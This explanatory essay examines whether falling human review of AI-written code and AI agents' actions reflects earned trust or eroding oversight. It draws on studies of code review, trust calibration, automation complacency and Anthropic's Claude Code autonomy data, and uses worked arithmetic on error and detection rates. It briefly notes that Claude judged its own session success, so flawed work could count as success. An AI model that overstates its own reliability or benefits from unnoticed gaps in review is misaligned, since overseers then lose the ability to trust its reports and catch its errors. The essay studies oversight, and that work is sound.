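# How to tell earned trust from eroding oversight when human review of AI work declines

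## Why a falling review rate can mean two opposite things

Human review of AI work means that a person examines what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Software companies review code written by AI tools, and AI developers review the work of their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little direction. In several places, people now review a smaller share of this work than they did a year or two ago, or review it less closely. This may be because the AI has become reliable and people have sensibly moved their attention elsewhere, or because people are losing the ability to judge what the AI produces.

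In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and the share reviewed by at least one person had fallen from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

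The share of pull requests that merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. From this, He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't go as far as a manager who might conclude that the missing reviews had been a waste of time, because many defects, incidents and maintenance problems never lead to a revert, and the share of reverts shrinks anyway when the total number of pull requests grows.

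### What exactly has declined

The *review rate* is the share of AI outputs that a person examines before they take effect. It varies a good deal depending on what is counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests written by AI agents, and visible human participation in only about 16%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only agent-written pull requests that had merged. In that sample the review rate rose over time, as the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written code. The study also found that agent-written changes got either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who had set the agent to work counted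 as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

*Review depth* is the time and effort a person spends on each output they review, and it can fall while the review rate stays the same. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organisations. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, people reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and 2026, but their comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half. This is a rough measure of effort because it also falls when changes become longer and wordier, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that a change in such a measure does not prove poor understanding, nor a steady one good understanding. At the software company, review rate and depth fell together. Reviews containing a written comment went from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%,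 while silent approvals stayed near 50%, so nearly all of the decline was in reviews with written comments.

Review can also change the outcome less often over time. The usual measure is the *approval rate*, the share of reviewed outputs or agents' requests for permission to act that the reviewer accepts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that this rate rose with practice among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. A reviewer who approves everything may have had nothing to object to, or may have stopped looking. *Where does the rigor go?*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, relays a senior engineer's complaint that large AI-written changes tend to get a quick approval, which people then cite as proof that the AI is creating value. That reasoning is circular even if the code is excellent.

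### Trust, reliance and the ability to judge

*Trust* is a person's expectation that the AI will do the task properly. This definition follows Lee and See's work on automation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites that work for the definition of trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty, that an agent will help achieve a goal. *Reliance* is acting on AI output without checking it, whatever the person believes about it. When the review rate falls, reliance rises by definition, but trust may not have changed.

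People's reliance on a system doesn't always match their trust in it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it things anonymously. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system. Researchers still measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions.

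*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the AI's *reliability*, which is how often its output is correct for a specific kind of task and version of the model. A system that writes good unit tests may write poor security code, and a new version may be worse than the old one at something the old one did well.

On the human side, the *detection rate* is the share of errors in examined work that reviewers find. *Evaluative capacity* is the detection rate they could reach if they had adequate time and paid attention. A tired expert with forty changes to approve before lunch may have a low detection rate but undiminished capacity, because she would find the errors with more time. Someone who never learned how the system works would still miss them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take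 ownership of research that models drive. Losing the will lowers the detection rate, while losing the ability lowers evaluative capacity, which takes much longer to restore.

### An example with identical records

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a month and 500 of them (5%) contain an error. People review every output and catch 400 of the errors (80%). The other 100 become *escaped errors*, which are errors that take effect because nobody reviewed the output or because the reviewer missed them.

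Later, the system again produces 10,000 outputs, but people review only 2,000, chosen at random. They find 8 errors. The review rate has fallen from 100% to 20%. If reviewers reject only faulty work, the approval rate has risen from 96% to 99.6%.

One possibility is that the AI improved and its error rate is now 0.5%. The 10,000 outputs then contain 50 errors, 10 of them in the reviewed sample. If reviewers still catch 80% of the errors in that sample, they find 8 and miss 2. The other 40 errors are in outputs nobody reviewed, so 42 go undetected in total.

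The other possibility is that the AI did not improve. There are still 500 errors, 100 of them in the sample, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen to 8%, so they find 8 and miss 92. Another 400 errors are in work nobody reviewed, so 492 escape in total.

The review records are the same in both cases, with 2,000 outputs examined and 8 rejected. The number of errors found equals the number of outputs reviewed times the error rate times the detection rate. Since the records give only the number reviewed and the number of errors found, they fix the product of the two rates, here 0.4%, but not either rate alone. An error rate of 1% with a detection rate of 40% fits just as well, and lets 92 errors escape. The records do show that the AI, the reviewers or both changed, because otherwise the sample would have turned up about 80 errors, ten times as many as it did.

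Random sampling keeps the arithmetic simple, but in practice the sample is often not random. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading AI companies. At one of these companies, Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, AI filters them further, and people read about 50. Their findings cannot simply be scaled up to the unread transcripts, because the monitors and filters determined which ones they read.

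Telling the two possibilities apart requires evidence from outside the routine review. A *planted error*, a fault deliberately put into the work, shows whether reviewers catch it. An *independent outcome check* gives evidence of whether the work is correct without relying on the review being judged, for example through a later failure in use or a second examination by other people. A *track record*, the record of a system's past successes and failures, helps only to the extent that its entries come from such a check. If "success" means that a reviewer approved the output, the record lists faulty outputs as successes whenever the reviewer missed the fault.

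### Two questions and four combinations

In the example, we don't know whether the work is reliable or whether people can still judge it, and learning one would not tell us the other. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, make a similar distinction for AI systems that do scientific research, asking both whether an agent can finish a research task and whether anyone can verify its claims. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Reviewers' ability to judge work therefore depends partly on the materials available to them, since even an expert with unlimited time will struggle to check a result if nobody can repeat the run that produced it.

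The two questions give four combinations. The table uses the example's numbers and assumes that reviewers have enough time and pay attention, so they detect as much as their capacity allows.

| The AI's work | Evaluative capacity | Errors found in 2,000 reviewed | Errors that escape | Errors that would escape if people reviewed all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (0.5% errors) | Intact (80%) | 8 | 42 | 10 |
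| Reliable (0.5% errors) | Lost (8%) | about 1 | 49 | 46 |
| Unreliable (5% errors) | Intact (80%) | 80 | 420 | 100 |
| Unreliable (5% errors) | Lost (8%) | 8 | 492 | 460 |

When reviewers can still catch errors and the work is unreliable, cutting review does a lot of damage, but the damage is easy to see and fix. Eighty rejections in a sample of 2,000 are hard to overlook, and returning to full review reduces escaped errors from 420 to 100. When reviewers can no longer catch most errors, full review achieves almost nothing. An order to "put a human back in the loop" would require five times as much reviewing from this team and prevent only 32 of the 492 escaped errors.

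The hardest of the four cases to notice is the one where the AI's work is reliable but the team couldn't tell if it got worse. Only 49 errors escape, against 42 for a team that can judge the work, and users of the product would not notice the difference. Suppose a new version of the model then brings the error rate back to 5%. A team that can judge the work would see the number of errors it catches rise from 8 to 80. The team that can't would see its number rise from about 1 to 8, which is what a capable team catches when the AI is reliable, while its escaped errors rise from 49 to 492. Reducing review was harmless for this team as long as the AI stayed reliable, but the team could not tell when that changed.

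### Workload as a third cause

Review can also decline because there is too much to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. It looks as if reviewers were spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work. They were also about as likely to review AI-written pull requests as other ones by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. If reviewers had come to trust the AI in particular, we would expect them to skip its work first.

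Engineers elsewhere describe the same pressure on review. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, which is a worry about ability more than time. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the results.

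Overload alone doesn't show that the AI is reliable or that reviewers have lost their skill. In the example, reviewers with a detection rate of 8% could still have a capacity of 80% but only a minute for each output. They need more time or less to review. However, practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected argue that shallow review deprives people of the practice that keeps them good at reviewing. If they are right, a few years of overload would reduce reviewers' capacity too. This hypothesis comes from engineers' accounts of their work, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it.

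Pistillo and colleagues say the decline in review is eroding human oversight of AI, and Bodkin and colleagues say people are ceasing to understand what they approve. But some of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection defend selective review as a way to direct attention to the changes that matter. An engineer quoted by Thoughtworks takes a third position, that tests and other automated checks should determine whether work is correct, rather than human readers.

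## When reliance on a machine is justified: trust calibration and the right amount of checking

Defenders and critics of a lower review rate both accept that it can be right to act on a machine's work without checking it, but they disagree about whether this is true of today's AI work. Psychologists and engineers began studying when such reliance is justified long before AI systems wrote code. Their subjects were mostly pilots, ships' crews and industrial plant operators.

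*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

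In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* to mean relying on automation when that isn't justified, and *disuse* to mean rejecting automation when relying on it would be. In the review of AI work, misuse means letting through outputs that needed checking, and disuse means spending hours checking outputs that are almost always right.

### Three ways for trust to miss the mark

Lee and See distinguish three properties of well-placed trust. The first is *calibration*, which is how closely trust matches a system's actual reliability. A reviewer who expects an AI system to be right 99% of the time overtrusts it if it is right only 90% of the time. The A320 pilots overtrusted their autopilot, while the paper-mill operators undertrusted their automation.

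*Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a team uses three AI tools that are right 81%, 90% and 99% of the time, but expects them to be right 89%, 90% and 91% of the time. The team's expectations are correct on average, but it overtrusts the worst tool and undertrusts the best. If it bases the amount of review on those expectations, it will review all three about equally.

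*Specificity* is whether people trust the right part of the system at the right time. Suppose an AI agent gets 99% of routine code changes right but only 80% of database migrations, which alter how a company stores its data. If migrations make up 5% of its work, its overall reliability is about 98%. A team that expects 98% reliability on every task is right about the average but will be surprised by one migration in five. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. With low temporal specificity, trust follows the long-run average and does not drop when circumstances change. The Royal Majesty's crew seem to have made this mistake, since they kept trusting the navigation system after it had malfunctioned.

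A single review rate for all of a company's AI work is therefore weak evidence of whether the company's trust is well placed. Reviewing 20% of outputs could be sensible if the 20% includes the migrations and reckless if it doesn't.

### Trust with the right cause

Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. A team that trusts its AI because the interface looks professional may happen to have bought a reliable one. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, rule out such cases by calling trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

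On their account, a person who trusts an AI system accepts being vulnerable to it, which requires seeing that it could fail and that failure would be bad. The trust must also concern an explicit "contract", something specific the person expects of the system. A team might trust an agent to write code that passes the tests without trusting it to write secure code, and saying only that the team "trusts the AI" would hide this difference.

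*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses the same causal definition. According to the review, warranted trust should usually be appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted. One way to tell whether trust is warranted is to ask whether it would fall if the system got worse. In the earlier example of a team with a reliable AI and reviewers who could no longer judge its work, any trust the team had in the AI was calibrated but not warranted, because it would not have fallen when a worse version arrived.

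Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust: observing how the system reasons and observing how it behaves. Both require someone who can judge what they observe, although it needn't be the person who relies on the system. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, a team with weak reviewers could have warranted trust in an AI system if competent outsiders tested it and would withdraw approval if it got worse.

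It also matters which errors people can anticipate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right only half the time. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another, a user can rely on it for the first kind. They conclude that trusting a model's correctness means trusting that one can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This supports selective review, provided that whoever selects the cases knows where the errors are, but explanations don't reliably provide that knowledge. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which users with more information about a model became worse at catching and correcting its mistakes, possibly because the information overloaded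 them.

### When a review is worth its cost

Even when trust in a machine is warranted, people still have to decide how much of its work to check. Review takes time, and errors range from trivial to ruinous, so a basic rule is to weigh the expected harm from missed errors against the time needed to catch them.

Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the reviewer's detection rate, *L* the loss avoided by catching an error, and *c* the cost of one review. If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is p × L. If someone does, they miss a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c of the review. The review therefore saves p × d × L on average, and it is worth doing when

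p × d × L > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c / (d × L).

Suppose an error costs $2,000, a review costs $20 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Review then pays when the chance of an error is above 20 / (0.8 × 2,000), which is 1.25%. If an error would cost $200,000, review pays above 0.0125%, or one error in 8,000 outputs. So it can make sense to accept an AI's changes to an internal dashboard without review but read every line it writes for a payment system, even if it is equally reliable at both.

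Now suppose that errors cost $2,000 again but reviewers catch only 20% of them. Review then pays only when the chance of an error is above 5%. If the AI makes errors in 3% of its outputs, the first team should review every output and the second should review none. The second team's manager can correctly calculate that review wastes money, but it does so only because the reviewers catch so few errors. Without review, the second team loses an average of $60 per output, while the first team loses $32, including the cost of review.

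In the example with identical records, the rule gives the same answer whether the AI had improved or the reviewers had got worse. Whether a review pays depends on p × d, which the records show was 0.4% in both cases. The table applies the same costs, $2,000 for an error and $20 for a review, to all four combinations.

| Chance of error (p) | Detection rate (d) | Saved by one review | Worth $20? | Expected loss per output without review |
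|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | $8 | No | $10 |
| 0.5% | 8% | $0.80 | No | $10 |
| 5% | 80% | $80 | Yes | $100 |
| 5% | 8% | $8 | No | $100 |

A manager who looked only at the records would stop reviewing in both original cases, since each review saves $8 and costs $20. If the AI has improved, this is the right decision and there is little more to gain. If the reviewers have got worse, the company is losing $100 on every output, and restoring their detection rate to 80% would save it $60 per output after paying for the reviews, or $600,000 a month on 10,000 outputs. The rule helps a company decide whether its current reviews are worth paying for, but not whether it should have better ones.

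The rule also leaves out some effects of review. Reviewers can wrongly reject good work, which adds to the cost of review. But reviews also show the company how often the AI is wrong, and they may keep reviewers in practice. If the chance of an error is 1% and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a company following the rule would review nothing, and nobody would notice if the chance rose to 5%. Some review is worth paying for to measure the error rate, even when it costs more than it saves by catching errors.

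### The dispute over complacency

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people monitor automation too little because it seems to be working. In several laboratory studies, participants became worse at noticing failures when the automation had been highly and consistently reliable. A natural reading is that reliable machines make people careless.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, so even if they divide their attention perfectly, they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked the automation, and then show that they checked it less often. Moray used "scepticism" for checking more often than that and "eutactic" behaviour for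 checking the right amount.

The objection applies to AI work. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of errors, review is not justified under the checking rule at these costs. All 50 errors in a month's 10,000 outputs then go uncaught. A journalist who found one of them could write a story about careless engineers, even though the engineers were right not to check.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the idea to data from an earlier experiment. It modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one of several tasks automated, and assigned a penalty to departures from it. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable did incur larger penalties. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the view that they monitored poorly because of complacency. The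 best strategy in this model was also the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas under the checking rule a more reliable system needs less checking. So researchers can agree that complacency means falling below the optimum and still disagree about who is complacent, because they penalize different things.

Lee and See report another result that should make us cautious about equating a trusting attitude with poor monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%.

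Parasuraman and Manzey argued the other side in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, which is compatible with Moray's view, since busy people have to look away from something. But it appeared in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They describe a related problem, *automation bias*, in which people miss problems that a decision aid fails to flag, or follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice is harder to excuse as sensible rationing of attention, because the person has seen the advice and acts on it.

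Better evidence comes from experiments that compare the checks people made with the checks they needed to make. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two other small tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check each diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows. For every diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it and measured what share of them each student looked at.

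The researchers had warned all the students that the aid could fail, but the students looked at only about 60% of the necessary readings on average during the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair. The students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the necessary readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

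This largely answers Moray, because it compares people's behaviour with a standard instead of only counting their mistakes. But the standard is complete verification, however much effort it takes. Under the checking rule, a student who had other things to do and an aid that had always been right might have had good reason to check less. Bahner and colleagues show that people who checked less were more likely to be misled, but not that checking less was unjustified.

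About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They had done all the checking the standard required and still missed the error. This is only a handful of people, since the analysis included 23 students, but it shows that thorough checking doesn't guarantee detection. That matters when researchers judge code reviewers by how much effort they put in.

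Bahner and colleagues also tested whether experiencing failures makes people check more. During training, half the students worked with an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two faults out of ten, while the other half received only the warning. The first time the alarm failed in the main test, 80% of the warning-only group overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first failure had taught the warning-only group to check more.

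Students who had experienced missed alarms monitored the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more but did not watch for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues regard this pattern as functional specificity of the kind Lee and See recommend, and it is, in the sense that a fault in one function is not always evidence about another. It also means that after a bad migration, a software team may read migrations carefully for months while paying no more attention to security.

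### Scoring acceptance and rejection separately

Reviewers can go wrong by accepting faulty work or by rejecting good work, so a measure of how often they go along with the AI will not show whether they rely on it appropriately. One such measure, the *switch fraction*, is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer differs from it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes such measures as descriptive because they show how much people rely on AI, not whether they should.

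Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures to deal with this, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adopts them. Both cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their own answer when they are right.

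Suppose two people each disagree with the AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 60 of these cases and the person in 40. The first person switches to the AI's answer in 54 of the 60 cases where it is right and 6 of the 40 where it is wrong. The second switches in 36 of the 60 and 24 of the 40. Both switch 60 times, so their switch fractions are identical. But the first person scores 90% for relative AI reliance and 85% for relative self-reliance, and gets 88 answers correct, while the second scores 60% and 40% and gets 52 correct. The second person switches 60% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so their switching is unrelated to the quality of the advice.

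These measures require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Most experiments are set up this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that 20 of 22 studies asked for decisions in sequence. Code reviewers almost never write their own version of a change before reading the AI's, so the nearest equivalents for them are the share of correct outputs they approve and the share of faulty outputs they reject (the detection rate). A reviewer who approves everything approves 100% of correct outputs but has a detection rate of 0%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 95% of that reviewer's decisions are also right, so accuracy alone would make them look like a good reviewer.

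It is also unclear how to improve people's scores. In the same 22 studies, the techniques researchers tried improved appropriate reliance in 7, worsened it in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are a weak guide to what experienced engineers would do.

### Reliability is something the overseer has to estimate

All of these standards depend on how reliable the AI really is. Trust is calibrated if it matches that reliability, the checking rule uses the true chance of an error, and scoring acceptance and rejection requires knowing which outputs were correct. In an experiment, the researcher knows these things, usually because they built the task. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 publications on calibrating people's trust in automated systems and included only studies that defined how capable the system was, since otherwise nobody could judge whether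 a change in trust was appropriate. All of those studies took place online or in laboratories rather than in the field.

A software company doesn't know its AI's true error rate and must estimate it, often from the errors its own reviewers find. If the reviewers in the example with identical records now catch 8% of errors but believe they still catch 80%, they will infer that the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and, at the costs above, stop reviewing its work. They will think their trust is calibrated because it matches their estimate, but the true error rate is ten times as high.

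## The case that people review less because the AI has earned it

Defenders of a lower review rate argue that attention is scarce, that checking work that is almost always right wastes it, and that people who use AI every day learn which work needs checking. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, by a manager on the team behind the company's coding agent, Claude Code, describes the new norm as "human review where it matters". The manager wants specialists to read security-sensitive code and a lawyer to judge legal risk, and expects the work that needs a human to change with each new model.

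Reading everything that AI agents produce is already impractical at Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia, the company's October 2026 study of its own workforce estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half their working time to read their own agents' output. Sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, spent 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026) reports from the same study that employees build tools to avoid checking each piece of work separately.

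The argument runs as follows:

1. People don't have enough attention to check all of the AI's work carefully.
2. The AI has become so reliable at some kinds of task that checking them finds few errors.
3. People who use the AI a lot learn which tasks these are, and where errors tend to turn up in the rest.
4. They check the reliable work less and spend the time they save on work where errors are more likely or would do more harm.

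If all of this is true, a falling review rate is an improvement and follows from the checking rule. To show that it is true of real users, defenders need evidence that the AI became more reliable at the tasks people stopped checking, that people's trust grew for that reason and not out of habit or fatigue, and that people spent the time saved on checking riskier work. If they only used the time to produce more, skipping the checks might still be justified, but nobody could say that oversight had improved.

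### How engineers came to delegate more

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they had gradually given Claude harder tasks. One engineer compared this to learning to rely on Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes where just the last mile was unfamiliar, and eventually for the daily commute. The engineer had likewise begun by asking Claude for code only in programming languages they didn't know.

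The comparison leaves out how quickly people discover mistakes. A bad route makes a driver late the same day, whereas a security hole can go unnoticed for months. Drivers therefore get frequent evidence about whether their trust is justified, but engineers may not.

Other engineers chose what to delegate by how easily they could check it. One praised Claude for tasks "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Engineers also handed over throwaway code, boring tasks and self-contained parts of a project, and kept most design decisions for themselves. Their delegation was selective, as it would be if the AI had earned their trust, but much of it reflected a preference for work that is easy to check rather than work that needs no checking. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

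Anthropic also analysed 200,000 records of its staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff were giving Claude less guidance while the average difficulty of their tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

The interviews somewhat support the idea that experience teaches people where to look. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. But the interviewees all worked for Anthropic, and their survey answers were not anonymous.

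### What Anthropic measured in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covered users beyond the company's own staff. It drew on Claude Code sessions and on nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built with the company's public API, which lets other software use Claude.

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

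But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic reads these two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Their more frequent interruptions suggest that they are still paying attention. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action.

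Two other findings from the same study favour this reading. Users interrupted more on complex tasks than on simple ones, which suggests that they were directing their attention to harder work. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so users didn't have to spot every difficulty themselves. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

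Among the company's own staff, Claude's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the closest the study comes to showing that people intervened less because the AI got better.

### Other explanations for the two trends

The study compares newer users with more experienced ones, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day, weekends included.

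Suppose 1,000 people sign up, and 200 of them turn off manual approval from the start while the other 800 never do. If 500 of those 800 stop using the product, the share of users working without manual approval rises from 20% to 40% (200 of the remaining 500), although nobody has changed how they review the AI's work. Following the same people over time would show how much of the observed increase came from people leaving.

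A new user who sees a bad command can refuse it when Claude asks for permission, but someone who has turned off these requests has to interrupt. If refusals don't count as interruptions, the interruption rate will rise even when people correct Claude as often as before. For example, a user might at first refuse actions in four turns out of a hundred and interrupt Claude in five others, and later interrupt it in nine. This would be a change of strategy, as Anthropic says, but it wouldn't show that the user was paying closer attention.

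Longer turns could have a similar effect, because they contain more actions at which a user might interrupt. If a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting after each action, they will interrupt about 5% of turns with 10 actions and about 9% of turns with 19. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

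The two trends also don't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt. Suppose that sessions without manual approval account for 40% of experienced users' turns, and that people interrupt 5% of those turns. If they interrupt about 12% of turns in their other sessions, the overall rate is still 9%. In that case, the users who had stopped approving actions would interrupt no more often than beginners.

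People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that users were providing missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

### Whether trust followed reliability

The doubled success rate among Anthropic's staff is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded, so work that merely looked correct could have counted as a success. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 45% to 90% would be a good reason to intervene less, but a rise from 20% to 40% would leave most of the hardest tasks failing. The success rate covers only those hardest tasks, while the fall in interventions is an average across sessions.

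Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) reports on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The more a person knew about the subject of the task, the more work Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. This fits the claim that capable people delegate more and get good results. But people can know a subject without having learned where Claude goes wrong, and the study accepted evidence of success such as passing tests or committed code, even though code that meets those criteria can still contain faults.

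Even if reliability rose, trust may have risen for other reasons. In Anthropic's February study, the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. It thinks current models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

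If that is right, users had trusted Claude too little and were correcting the mistake. But the smooth increase fits poorly with the claim that trust follows reliability. People with well-calibrated trust should change how they use the AI soon after a much better model arrives. Steady growth from one model to the next could mean that trust is catching up with the AI's reliability, or that it grows whenever nothing seems to go wrong.

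A month after the autonomy study, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, as another reason to want fewer requests. The recorded setting doesn't show whether someone turned the requests off because Claude had earned their trust or because they were tired of clicking.

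Independent researchers have found both motives. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 32% of those 107 said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, and about 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and that permission systems shouldn't treat it as a preference.

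The settings became even harder to interpret in August 2026, when "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier screens Claude's actions instead of the user approving each one. Vonk (2026) had chosen it in June, but points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. A further rise in sessions without manual approval would therefore be weak evidence of trust.

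### Where the saved attention goes

Anthropic's data from the public API are hard to reconcile with the idea that people shift their attention to harder work. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper bounds because they are Claude's estimates, which sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

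Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more. If the number of steps is the reason, people supervise complex tasks less because they can't keep up, whether or not the AI has earned their trust. The figures also exclude any review customers do later, where Anthropic can't see it.

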